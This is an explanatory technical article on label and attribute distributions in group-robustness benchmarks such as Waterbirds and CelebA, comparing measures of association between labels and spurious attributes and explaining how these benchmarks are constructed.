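# Label and Attribute Distributions in Real Datasets and in Robustness Benchmarks

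## What is the joint distribution of labels and attributes, and why does it matter?

The joint distribution of labels and attributes is the share of examples in a dataset that have each combination of the two. A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to assign a label to an input, such as the kind of bird in a photograph. An attribute is any other property of an example, such as the background of a photograph, the sex of the person in it, or the hospital where an X-ray was taken. If an attribute often occurs with a label, the classifier may rely on the attribute and then fail on examples that have one without the other. The joint distribution affects both what a classifier learns and whether a test will reveal this failure.

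Researchers compare training methods for this problem on public datasets that serve as benchmarks. One of the most common is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The label is the kind of bird and the attribute is the background. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list the counts for its 4,795 training images:

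| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

### Reading a two-by-two table

Let y denote the label and a the attribute. Each of the four inner cells represents a group, which is all the examples that share one combination of y and a. Some authors define groups by the attribute alone, so all images on water would form one group. Dividing the four cells by 4,795 gives the joint distribution: 73.0% landbirds on land, 3.8% landbirds on water, 1.2% waterbirds on land and 22.0% waterbirds on water.

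The totals at the edges of the table give the marginal distributions, which are 76.8% landbirds and 23.2% waterbirds for the label, and 74.1% land and 25.9% water for the attribute. Marginals don't show how the label and attribute are associated. If background were unrelated to the kind of bird, 23.2% of the 1,241 water images, or about 288, would contain waterbirds, but 1,057 do.

A conditional distribution comes from looking at only one row or column. Waterbirds appear in 85.2% of images with a water background and 1.6% of those with a land background. If waterbird is the positive label, these percentages are the base rates for each background.

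How strongly a label and an attribute appear to be linked depends on which one is held fixed. In Waterbirds, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its matching background, but only 85% of the images with a water background show a waterbird. This is because landbirds are more than three times as numerous, so even the 5% of them placed on water account for 184 images. The difference is much larger in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs on which researchers often train models to recognize blond hair, with sex as the attribute. By the counts that LaBonte and colleagues give for its training set, women make up 94% of the blond people, but only 24% of the women are blond. For a model that has detected only that a face is a woman's, "not blond" is therefore the better guess, even though the 94% figure makes sex look like a strong clue to hair color.

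Three numbers are enough to fix the whole table, because the four shares must add up to one. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, use the two marginals and one conditional probability. For Waterbirds, let p = 0.2321 be the share of waterbirds, q = 0.2588 the share of water backgrounds, and τ = 0.8517 the probability of a waterbird given a water background. The cells follow:

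- waterbirds on water: qτ = 0.220
- landbirds on water: q(1 − τ) = 0.038
- waterbirds on land: p − qτ = 0.012
- landbirds on land: 1 − p − q + qτ = 0.730

The three numbers constrain one another. No cell can be negative, so τ cannot exceed p/q. If an attribute value is twice as common as a label, at most half of the examples with that value can have that label.

### Why ordinary training may rely on the background

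The usual way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which searches for the model with the lowest average loss over the training examples. Loss is a numerical penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction. The overall average is a weighted average of the groups' average losses, with each group weighted by its share of the data, so landbirds on land get 73.0% of the weight and waterbirds on land get 1.2%.

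A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and "landbird" otherwise, errs on 184 + 56 = 240 training images. It is therefore right on 95.0% of the training set, compared with 76.8% for always answering "landbird". The background is also easier to recognize than the bird. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a comparison on Waterbirds between a bird classifier and a background classifier. Both fit the training images perfectly, but on new images from the same distribution the background classifier reached 96% accuracy and the bird classifier 88%.

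The 240 exceptions have little effect on the average. Misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land raises the error rate by 1.2 percentage points, the same as misclassifying 56 of the 3,498 landbirds on land. A model that cannot fit all its training data tends to misclassify the small group. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they strongly penalized large weights, which kept their network from fitting every image. The ERM model still classified 97.6% of the training images correctly, but only 35.7% of those in its worst group.

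That explanation is incomplete, because the bird alone determines the label, so a model that used only the bird could in principle make no errors. Large networks with ordinary settings do fit all the training images, including the 56. In the same paper, such a network had 100% training accuracy in every group, but its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. The network had fitted the exceptions without learning anything from them that carried over to new images.

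Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, attribute this to memorization. A large enough network can use the background to classify most images and memorize the few exceptions using details specific to each one. When the background is the clearer signal, this takes less memorization than relying on the bird for every image. In simulated data, the researchers varied the share of examples that followed the association. When the share was 90%, making the model larger hurt performance on its worst group, even though the training objective weighted all groups equally. The larger model no longer had this disadvantage when the share was 50%.

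In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reproduced the effect in a linear model and proved why it happens there. They generated 1,000 training examples with 300 features. One feature equaled the label. Another, the shortcut, agreed with the label 90% of the time but had ten times the scale. The rest were noise. ERM fitted the training data perfectly, but accuracy stayed below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It was about 90% on examples that followed the shortcut and about 30% on the others.

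Many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and gradient training on this kind of loss moves toward the one with the smallest weights that still separate the two labels by a fixed margin. A shortcut feature with a large scale needs only a small weight, and small weights on the noise features can fit the exceptions, so training can favor the shortcut. The proof requires a sufficiently large-scale shortcut, few exceptions and many noise features, so it explains why ERM may rely on a background but doesn't show that it always must.

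Average accuracy hides the problem, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. The background-only rule has an average accuracy of 95.0% on the training set and a worst-group accuracy of zero. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds depends a good deal on the training setup. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, obtained 74.9% over five runs, well above the 60.0% of 2019. When they removed the 240 exceptions, which make up 5% of the training set, it fell to 33.4%. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) gives a range of 20% to 84% for ERM across its settings on Waterbirds and CelebA, but the analysis leaves out 33 of 200 runs that fell below a floor for their training method, so the true spread may be wider.

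Such a gap may also come from sources other than the training table. Roder and Schweighofer also tested general-purpose models without training them on Waterbirds. CLIP, which matches images to text, scored 31.5% in its worst group and 60.0% overall. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, scored 70.6% in its worst group and 86.5% overall, even with instructions to ignore the background. These models may have learned similar associations from earlier training data, or some of the pasted images may be harder to classify.

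Group robustness methods try to raise worst-group accuracy. Some reweight the loss so that rare groups count for more, and others resample the data so that every group appears equally often in training. Still others retrain only the last layer of an ERM-trained network, often on a group-balanced set of examples. In the 2019 Waterbirds paper, sampling groups equally raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0%, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 95.1%.

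### Spurious and sensitive attributes

Background in Waterbirds is a spurious attribute because it is associated with the label in the training data, but the association is not expected to hold when a model is used. That expectation is a prediction about future data and may turn out to be wrong. An attribute is sensitive if unequal treatment across its values is a moral or legal concern. Whether an attribute is sensitive depends on what people are owed, which can't be determined by counting examples.

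Machine learning papers use "spurious correlation" in different senses. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers for what they meant by "spurious". In 44% of them the objection was that a correlation fails to generalize, and in 28% that it is harmful; a paper could fall under both. Only 4% used the statistical definition, a correlation without a causal link. Anyone reading that a method "removes spurious correlations" therefore has to check which meaning is intended.

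Sex can be spurious, sensitive, both or neither, depending on the task:

- **Sensitive but not spurious.** Most nurses are women, and a model that assumes a nurse is a woman will often be right for years to come. Bell and Wang point out that such a model still reinforces a stereotype. The objection does not depend on the association breaking down.
- **Spurious but hardly sensitive.** In one large photo collection, skateboards appear more often with men. A skateboard detector that relies on this may do badly on other photographs, but a missed skateboard seldom wrongs anyone.
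- **Both.** Pneumonia may be more common in one sex at the hospitals that supplied the training X-rays and not elsewhere. A detector that uses sex as a clue would then lose accuracy at a new hospital, and it would also miss more cases in one sex.
- **Neither.** Breast cancer is far more common in women everywhere, and a risk model that takes this into account serves patients of both sexes.

Bell and Wang note that researchers treat the link between hair color and sex in CelebA, a popular benchmark, as spurious because sex is a sensitive attribute, but that relying on this link is unlikely to do significant representational harm. A good score on CelebA is therefore weak evidence that a method prevents harm to people.

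The two concerns can still lead to the same remedy. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, work through the pneumonia example. Suppose a model satisfies separation, a common fairness criterion, which means that its predictions have the same distribution for men and women among patients with pneumonia, and also among patients without it. The expected loss for sick patients is then the same for both sexes, and so is the expected loss for healthy patients. The overall loss therefore stays the same if the association between sex and pneumonia shifts and the new hospital has a different mix of men and women among the sick. This assumes that pneumonia is equally common overall at the new hospital, and that X-rays of, say, sick women look the same there.

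### The benchmark, the collected dataset and deployment

A model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy in each group, weighted by the group's share of the data. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describe training and test data as mixtures of the same groups in different proportions. Changing the proportions alone can greatly change overall accuracy. For example, the background-only rule is right on 95.0% of the Waterbirds training images, but it would be right on only half of the test images, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water.

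The proportions of labels and attributes can describe a benchmark, a collected dataset, or the deployment distribution, and these are easy to confuse. In a benchmark like Waterbirds, a designer chose the proportions. In a collected dataset, they result from how somebody gathered the data, usually for another purpose. The deployment distribution is that of the data a model receives in use, and often nobody has measured it.

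CelebA is both a collected dataset and a benchmark. Blond men make up 0.9% of its training images, a proportion no benchmark designer chose, but researchers did choose to study hair color and sex rather than some other pair of its attributes. A collected dataset may also differ from the data a model is used on in deployment. Bell and Wang describe a pneumonia detector, trained on X-rays from American hospitals, that had learned to use the metal token technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image. Each hospital placed the token slightly differently, so its position was a clue to how common the disease was there. Nobody had designed that association, and it would be of no use at a hospital with a different practice.

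In the Waterbirds table, the two large cells lie on the diagonal, so each background has a different dominant label. Kuang and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks generally have this diagonal distribution and that the collected datasets they examined do not. If they are right, researchers have been choosing methods using data that differ in a basic way from the data people will apply them to. It remains unclear how large that difference is, where it comes from, and whether a method that performs best on diagonal data still helps when the associations are weaker, lopsided or confined to a few examples. Direct evidence is limited to a handful of studies and a small number of label and attribute pairs, so the answer depends heavily on how one measures an association.

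## How can the association between label and attribute be measured?

Several measures of association are in use, and two datasets that look alike on one of them can look very different on another. Waterbirds and CelebA are a good example. Rudner and colleagues list the counts for CelebA's training images, with hair color as the label and sex as the attribute:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
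| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 | 24,267 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 | 138,503 |
| Total | 94,509 | 68,261 | 162,770 |

The weakest definition of an association includes any difference in how common a label is, however small. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, counts a label and an attribute value as spuriously correlated if P(y|a) ≠ P(y), meaning that the label is more or less common among examples with that value than in the whole training set. In CelebA, 14.9% of people are blond, compared with 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men, so both sexes are spuriously correlated with blond hair under this definition. Almost any attribute in a finite dataset would also meet it, because two shares rarely match exactly, so comparing datasets requires measuring the size of the difference.

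### Conditional shares

The simplest measure is P(a|y), the share of a label's examples that have a given attribute value. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 95% of the waterbirds in Waterbirds are on water. In CelebA, 94% of blond people are women. By this measure, the two datasets are almost equally biased.

Although 94% of the blond people in CelebA are women, most women in CelebA are not blond. The 94% figure leaves out how common women are among people who are not blond, where they make up 52%. Labeling every woman "blond" and every man "not blond" is correct for 55.1% of the training images, while labeling everyone "not blond" is correct for 85.1%. In Waterbirds, the matching rule based on background is correct for 95.0%. Most waterbirds are on water, and a water background also predicts a waterbird because water backgrounds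 (25.9%) are about as common as waterbirds (23.2%).

The gap is even wider in CXRMultisite, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues describe. It combines chest X-rays from two hospitals so that 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients come from the other. Only about 1.7% of all the images show pneumonia, so the share is low even at the hospital with most of the pneumonia patients, at about 13% based on the group sizes in the paper.

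P(y|a) is the probability of the label given the attribute. Kuang and colleagues prefer it to P(a|y) because a spurious attribute is usually easier to learn than the label, so the model can use it when predicting the label. In Waterbirds, 85.2% of birds on water backgrounds are waterbirds, and 98.4% of birds on land backgrounds are landbirds. In CelebA, 98.0% of men are not blond.

That last figure is weaker evidence of an association than the similar one for land, because 85.1% of all people in CelebA are not blond. If 98% of people in a dataset were not blond and hair color were unrelated to sex, the figure for men would also be 98%. Kuang and colleagues object to both conditional shares on the grounds that either can be high without any association if the marginals are skewed enough. Neither share means much unless it is compared with the matching marginal.

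### One number for the whole table

The entropy of a label, H(y) = −Σ P(y) ln P(y), measures uncertainty about the label in nats. It is zero when every example has the same label and 0.69 when two labels are equally common. The conditional entropy, H(y|a), is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) calls a dataset biased if a model could classify its examples by an attribute for which H(y|a) ≈ 0.

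Conditional entropy H(y|a) does not show how uncertain the label was before the attribute was known. In CXRMultisite, H(y) is only 0.09 nats even without knowing the hospital, because nearly every patient is healthy. This is already lower than H(y|a) in Waterbirds. Any dataset with a very rare label therefore looks biased when judged by H(y|a) alone.

Mutual information, I(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A), corrects this by subtracting what remains from the starting uncertainty. (A and Y are the attribute and label as variables, so H(Y|A) is the same quantity as H(y|a).) Yang and colleagues then put the result on a scale from 0 to 1 with normalized mutual information, 2I(A;Y)/(H(A) + H(Y)). It is 0 if label and attribute are independent and 1 if each determines the other. In nats, the steps are:

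| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the label, H(Y) | 0.542 | 0.421 |
| Entropy of the attribute, H(A) | 0.572 | 0.680 |
| Conditional entropy of the label | 0.169 | 0.363 |
| Mutual information | 0.373 | 0.058 |
| Normalized mutual information | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Background removes 69% of the uncertainty about the bird, and sex removes 14% of the uncertainty about hair color.

*Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) uses the same name for a different formula, mutual information divided by the joint entropy of label and attribute, which gives 0.50 for Waterbirds and 0.06 for CelebA. Normalizing can also change the order of datasets. Yang and colleagues report mutual information of 0.11 for NICO++, nearly twice the figure for CelebA. NICO++ is a benchmark with photographs of 60 classes in six settings such as grass or water. After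 normalization its figure falls to 0.04, well below CelebA's, because 60 labels have a high entropy.

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables. It multiplies the two cells on each diagonal of the table, subtracts one product from the other, and divides by the square root of the product of the four marginal totals. For Waterbirds:

phi = (1,057 × 3,498 − 184 × 56) / √(1,113 × 3,682 × 1,241 × 3,554) = 0.87

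The same calculation gives 0.31 for CelebA. These values are for the training sets. The counts that Rudner and colleagues report give a phi of 0 for the Waterbirds test set, which its designers balanced, and 0.26 for the CelebA test set.

Cramér's V extends phi to tables with more than two labels or attribute values. It is based on χ², the sum over all cells of (observed − expected)²/expected, where the expected count is the one implied by independence between label and attribute. V is √(χ²/(n·m)), where n is the number of examples and m is one less than the number of labels or of attribute values, whichever is smaller. In a two-by-two table, V equals the absolute value of phi. *Biased Heritage* (2025) uses V to measure how strongly facial expressions are associated with demographic attributes in image datasets.

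Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compared several such measures on 20 datasets of facial expressions and found that all of them ranked the datasets in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.91. They recommend Cramér's V because its values spread over more of the scale and because it comes with rules of thumb. When the label or the attribute has only two values, a V below 0.1 is weak, 0.1 to 0.3 is medium, and 0.3 to 0.5 is strong. By these rules the association in CelebA is just strong enough to count as strong, although its normalized mutual information of 0.11 looks weak. The comparison covered only one task, in which every association was weak or medium, and it used a model's guesses of the age, race and sex of the people shown. The measures may agree less closely on tables as extreme as that of Waterbirds.

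Phi can reach 1 only if the label and the attribute are equally common. In CelebA, 15% of people are blond and 58% are women, so even if every blond person were a woman, phi would be only 0.36. The observed phi of 0.31 is 86% of that maximum. In Waterbirds, the maximum is 0.93, and the observed phi is 93% of that.

Ducher's Z, which Dominguez-Catena and colleagues recommend for single cells, builds in this adjustment. For a combination that is more common than independence would make it,

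Z = (P(a,y) − P(a)P(y)) / (min(P(a), P(y)) − P(a)P(y)).

The denominator of Z is the largest excess that the marginals allow or, for a combination that is rarer than expected, the largest possible shortage. Z is 0.93 for waterbirds on water and 0.86 for blond women, so on this measure the two datasets are close again. Much of the contrast between 0.87 and 0.31 therefore comes from the mismatch between how common blond hair is and how common women are. Adjusting for that mismatch makes sense when the question is how scarce blond men are, given how many men and blond people there are, but not when the question is how well sex predicts hair color, because the mismatch is part of the reason sex predicts it poorly.

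### Measuring each attribute value separately

The single-number measures all combine the attribute's values, though some values may predict the label much better than others. In CelebA, a man is almost certainly not blond, but hair color is less certain among women than in the dataset as a whole (the entropy of the label is 0.55 nats among women and 0.42 overall). Kuang and colleagues argue that this unevenness is typical of collected datasets, while in existing benchmarks every attribute value predicts its label about equally well. They therefore want a separate measure for each value.

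They also object to comparing entropies, because two distributions can have the same entropy but different most likely labels. Suppose that 20% of all images show a waterbird, but 80% of images with a water background do. The entropy is 0.50 nats in both cases, although the more likely label has changed. In the real Waterbirds table, a water background raises the share of waterbirds from 23% to 85% but lowers the entropy only from 0.54 to 0.42 nats.

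Their alternative is bias magnitude, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the overall label distribution and the distribution given one attribute value:

KL(P(y), P(y|a)) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / P(y|a)]

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. For a water background, the sum over waterbirds and landbirds is

0.232 ln(0.232/0.852) + 0.768 ln(0.768/0.148) = −0.30 + 1.26 = 0.96 nats.

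Most of this comes from landbirds, which are common overall and scarce on water. The four magnitudes are:

| Attribute value | Share of images | Positive label overall | Positive label given the value | Bias magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 25.9% | 23.2% | 85.2% | 0.96 |
| Land | 74.1% | 23.2% | 1.6% | 0.43 |
| Men | 41.9% | 14.9% | 2.0% | 0.18 |
| Women | 58.1% | 14.9% | 24.2% | 0.03 |

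Bias prevalence turns these into a figure for the dataset. It is the total share of examples whose attribute value has a magnitude above a threshold θ:

prevalence = Σ P(a), summed over the values with magnitude greater than θ.

At θ = 0.1, both backgrounds in Waterbirds count, so its prevalence is 1. In CelebA, only men count, so its prevalence is 0.42. Kuang and colleagues report 0.08 for skateboards and sex in COCO, a large photo collection, and 0.15 for risk level and race in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk scores.

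The threshold also changes how one classifies individual examples. Nam and colleagues call an example bias-aligned if a rule based on the attribute alone classifies it correctly, and bias-conflicting otherwise. Kuang and colleagues apply these terms only to examples whose attribute value is above the threshold and call the rest bias-neutral. At θ = 0.1, Waterbirds has 4,555 aligned images, 240 conflicting ones and no neutral ones. CelebA has 66,874 aligned images (men who are not blond), 1,387 conflicting ones (blond men) and 94,509 neutral ones (all the women). Under Nam and colleagues' definition, with the rule that women are blond and men are not, the 71,629 women who are not blond would be conflicting, even though they are the largest group in the dataset.

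There is good reason to measure the association separately for each attribute value, but how uneven it looks depends partly on the choice of KL divergence. Waterbirds is itself uneven on this measure, with a magnitude for water more than twice that for land. In CelebA, the magnitude for men is almost seven times that for women, even though the differences in percentage points are similar. The share of people who are blond is 12.9 points lower among men than overall and 9.3 points higher among women. The magnitudes differ more because KL divergence depends on ratios, and men are blond about one-seventh as often as people overall, while women are blond only 1.6 times as often.

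For their proofs, Kuang and colleagues replace KL divergence with total variation distance, which for two labels is the difference between the two shares. In Waterbirds the distance is 0.62 for water and 0.22 for land, and in CelebA it is 0.13 for men and 0.09 for women. By this measure the associations in CelebA are still weaker, but Waterbirds has the larger imbalance between its two backgrounds.

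The proofs also use a different criterion for when a value is biased. They take the label that the value makes more common and divide the increase in its share by the largest increase possible:

(P(y|a) − P(y)) / (1 − P(y))

This ratio is 0.93 for land, 0.86 for men, 0.81 for water and 0.11 for women. Men rank above water by this measure, although water had by far the largest KL divergence. Kuang and colleagues regard the simplified version as consistent with the original because it meets the same requirements, but the two can produce different rankings of the most biased values.

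### Empty cells and thresholds

Bias magnitude is infinite if a label never occurs with an attribute value, because the formula divides by zero. Without its 1,387 blond men, CelebA would have an infinite magnitude for men, while phi would rise only from 0.31 to 0.34. With one blond man left, the magnitude would be 1.17, and with ten it would be 0.84. A few images or labeling errors can therefore change the magnitude a lot. Roder and Schweighofer made both of Waterbirds' magnitudes infinite by removing its 240 exceptions.

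Empty cells also occur in real benchmarks. To test whether models can handle unseen combinations, Yang and colleagues removed from the NICO++ training set every pairing of class and setting with fewer than 75 images. Any setting that lacks even one of the 60 classes has infinite magnitude and counts toward prevalence at every threshold, although the dataset's normalized mutual information is only 0.04.

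Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found a similar problem with normalized pointwise mutual information, which scores single cells from −1 to 1. In one dataset of facial expressions, people over 70 never appeared with the label "disgust" and seldom with "fear". The scores were −1 and −0.22, a large gap for two similar shortages. Ducher's Z gave closer scores of −1 and −0.9.

Reversing the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence avoids the infinities. KL(P(y|a), P(y)) stays finite when a cell is empty, and its average over the attribute values, weighted by their frequency, is the mutual information. In this order the magnitudes are 0.86 for water, 0.20 for land, 0.098 for men and 0.03 for women. The magnitude for men is now just below the threshold of 0.1, so the prevalence of CelebA drops from 0.42 to 0 even though the data are the same.

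Even with the order fixed, prevalence moves in jumps. An attribute with two values allows at most two levels above zero:

| Threshold (nats) | Prevalence in Waterbirds | Prevalence in CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, land no longer counts as a biased value in Waterbirds, so the 56 waterbirds on land, the rarest group and the standard example of bias-conflicting images, become neutral. The ranking of the two datasets is more stable than the numbers, since CelebA's prevalence does not exceed that of Waterbirds at any threshold. Kuang and colleagues likewise found lower prevalence in their collected datasets than in the benchmarks at every threshold they tried. It is therefore safer to say which dataset has more bias than to say how much more. A single prevalence figure should come with its threshold,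 its unit and the order of the distributions.

### How easily a model can detect the attribute

Every measure so far uses only the table of counts, which contains no information about the images or texts. Yang and colleagues point out that a model cannot exploit an association if it cannot easily infer the attribute from the input. They expect most of the attributes in their datasets to be easy to infer, because they are mainly words in a text or backgrounds in an image, but their measures do not test this.

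Nam and colleagues showed that the effect of an association can depend heavily on which of the two variables is the label. They used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own color. They trained models on data where 99% of the images followed this pattern, then tested them on images where digit and color were unrelated. A model trained to recognize the digit was right 50.3% of the time, compared with 96.4% for a model trained without the association. A model trained to recognize the color was right 99.97% of the time, practically the same as without the association. On images of everyday objects with different kinds of corruption, the association reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 22.7% when the object was the label, but only from 99.6% to 98.3% when the corruption was the label.

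Swapping the label and the attribute only transposes the table, so phi, Cramér's V and normalized mutual information are unchanged. The conditional shares and bias magnitudes barely change, because the ten digits are about equally common and so are the ten colors. Yet the association severely harmed the model when one of the two was the label and hardly harmed it when they were swapped. Nam and colleagues conclude that an association harms a model only when the attribute is easier to learn than the label.

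The table can therefore show which shortcuts are available, but finding out which ones a model uses requires training or testing it. For this reason, *UNMASK* separates the search for associated attributes in the data from a causal test of which ones the classifier relies on. Other researchers have proposed a statistic, K, that depends on both the model and the data.

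## How are benchmark distributions built, and why are they artificial?

Researchers build benchmarks for group robustness in three main ways: they make new images according to a recipe, sort or join existing images, or take a collected dataset as it is and choose one label and one attribute to study. A designer who makes the images can set how many have each combination of label and attribute, but one who starts from a collected dataset can only choose which label and attribute to study.

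### Making the examples

Two benchmarks are called Colored MNIST, and both add color to gray images of handwritten digits. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another. It then flips the label of a random 25% of the images, so even a model that recognizes every digit would predict the label correctly only 75% of the time. Finally, it colors each image red or green, with each color paired with one label. The color matches the label in 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in a second training set and 10% in the test set.

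Nam and colleagues used the other version, which has ten colors, one assigned to each digit. A fixed share of each digit's images, the aligned share, get that digit's color, and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine. The aligned share is 95%, 98%, 99% or 99.5%. With 60,000 training images, each unusual pairing of digit and color has about 33 images at 95% and about three at 99.5%. Corrupted CIFAR-10 is built the same way, with ten kinds of object in place of the digits and ten kinds of image damage, such as snow, fog or pixelation, in place of the colors.

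Each image in Waterbirds is a bird cut out of one real photograph and pasted onto another. Sagawa and colleagues took the birds from a collection of photographs that came with an outline of every bird, and used photographs of oceans, lakes, bamboo forests and broadleaf forests as backgrounds. They counted seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the backgrounds match the bird. Sagawa and colleagues don't say why they chose that share, but they published scripts that let others change the backgrounds and the group sizes.

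More recent benchmark designers can generate entire images. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds in six places, such as a beach, a jungle or a snowfield. A second model captioned each picture, and they discarded those whose captions lacked key words such as "dog". In the "one-to-one" version, each breed has its own background in 97% of its pictures in one training set and 87% in another. The remaining pictures of all four breeds share one neutral background. In the test set, each breed appears only on a background it never had in training, usually one that was paired with another breed.

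Spawrious differs slightly from the other synthetic benchmarks because its neutral background carries no information about the breed. Its four main backgrounds each occur with only one breed, so their bias magnitude is infinite. If the two training sets are the same size, 8% of the images are bias-neutral and the bias prevalence is 0.92 rather than 1.

### Sorting and joining existing images

BAR (Biased Action Recognition) contains photographs of six actions, such as climbing, diving and fishing. Nam and colleagues gathered them from two research datasets and Google Image Search. They chose a typical place for each action, such as a rock wall for climbing, and paid online workers to answer yes-or-no questions about what each picture showed. Pictures in the typical place went into the training set (1,941 images), and the others went into the test set (654 images). The photographs are real,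 but this sorting kept ice climbers and indoor climbers out of the training set, except where workers made mistakes.

In *MetaShift*, Liang and Zou (2022) used the object tags on over 100,000 photographs from Visual Genome to divide 410 classes into 12,868 overlapping subsets, such as cats with sinks or dogs with frisbees. Researchers can assemble training and test sets from these subsets. In the paper's main example of unequal groups, the label is cat or dog and the attribute is indoors or outdoors. Cats were already more often indoors and dogs more often outdoors, but Liang and Zou chose the strength of this correlation. They kept the training set at 1,700 images and set the combined share of outdoor cats and indoor dogs at 12%, 6% or 1% (17 images).

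CXRMultisite combines chest X-ray collections that two hospitals, one in Boston and one at Stanford, had already published. The benchmark's designers created the 90% association by dropping images so that most pneumonia patients come from Boston and most healthy patients from Stanford. Yang and colleagues report that the largest group, healthy patients at Stanford, makes up 88.5% of the 338,134 training images, while the smallest, pneumonia patients at Stanford, makes up 0.2%, or 574 images.

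The recipes for the ten-digit Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CXRMultisite all fix the share of each label's examples that have the matching attribute value. Whether this produces a diagonal distribution depends on how common the labels are. With two labels, let π be the share of positive examples and s the share of each label that has its matching value. The probability of a positive label given the value that matches it is then

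P(y = 1 | a = 1) = πs / [πs + (1 − π)(1 − s)].

This exceeds one half only if s > 1 − π. In Waterbirds, s is 0.95 and 1 − π is 0.77, so most images with water backgrounds show waterbirds. In CXRMultisite, s is 0.90 but 1 − π is 0.98, so even at the Boston hospital most patients are healthy. Constructing a benchmark deliberately therefore doesn't guarantee the diagonal pattern that Kuang and colleagues describe. Most synthetic benchmarks have it because their designers also keep the labels fairly balanced.

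### Choosing one pair from collected data

Each face in CelebA has 40 yes-or-no attributes, so there are 1,560 ways to choose one as the label and another as the spurious attribute. The usual benchmark uses just one of these pairs, with blond hair as the label and sex as the spurious attribute, and keeps the official training, validation and test sets.

MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, each labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote many of the second sentences, and they often used a negation when they had to write a contradiction. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence as their attribute. Label and attribute together define six groups, and the rarest contains pairs whose second sentence has one of these words but still follows from the first.

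CivilComments contains online comments labeled for toxicity. The attribute is whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. The association between toxicity and these mentions also comes from what people wrote, and the benchmark designers chose to study it.

The table compares the training sets. The figures for Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and Spawrious follow from the recipes, assuming labels are equally common and paired training sets are the same size. The BAR figures come from its published counts, and the rest come from Yang and colleagues.

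| Benchmark | Source of the association | Largest group | Smallest group | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, two labels | Coloring rule | 42.5% | 7.5% | Association reversed |
| Colored MNIST, ten labels, 95% aligned | Coloring rule | 9.5% | 0.06% | All pairings equally common |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 95% aligned | Rule for damaging images | 9.5% | 0.06% | All pairings equally common |
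| Waterbirds | Pasting rule | 73.0% | 1.2% | Each bird equally often on land and water |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | Instructions to an image generator | 23% | 0 (2% among pairings that occur) | Only new pairings |
| BAR | Sorting by typical place | 26.8% | 0 (8.4% among pairings that occur) | Only untypical places |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | Habits of pets and photographers, with the strength set by the designers | 34.7% | 8.6% | Balanced in Liang and Zou's version |
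| CXRMultisite | Dropping images from two hospitals | 88.5% | 0.2% | Same as training |
| CelebA | Collected photographs | 44.0% | 0.9% | Close to training |
| MultiNLI | Habits of crowd workers | 32.7% | 0.7% | Same as training |
| CivilComments | What people wrote online | 21.1% | 0.7% | Close to training |

Kuang and colleagues write that designers usually give the dominant groups a probability above 95%. That fits the higher settings of the ten-digit Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, but the figure is 95% in Waterbirds, 90% in CXRMultisite, as low as 88% in MetaShift, and 80% in one training set of the two-label Colored MNIST. As the last column shows, designers who controlled the images usually gave the test set a different distribution from the training set, while those who took the data as they found them mostly couldn't.

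### Why designers make the association strong

A benchmark on which ERM already does well can't show that another method is better. *Invariant Risk Minimization* explains that its flipped labels make the digit a worse predictor than the color, so "any algorithm purely minimizing training error will tend to exploit the color". ERM scored 17.1% on the test set, where guessing would score 50%. The same kind of network trained on gray images scored 73.0%.

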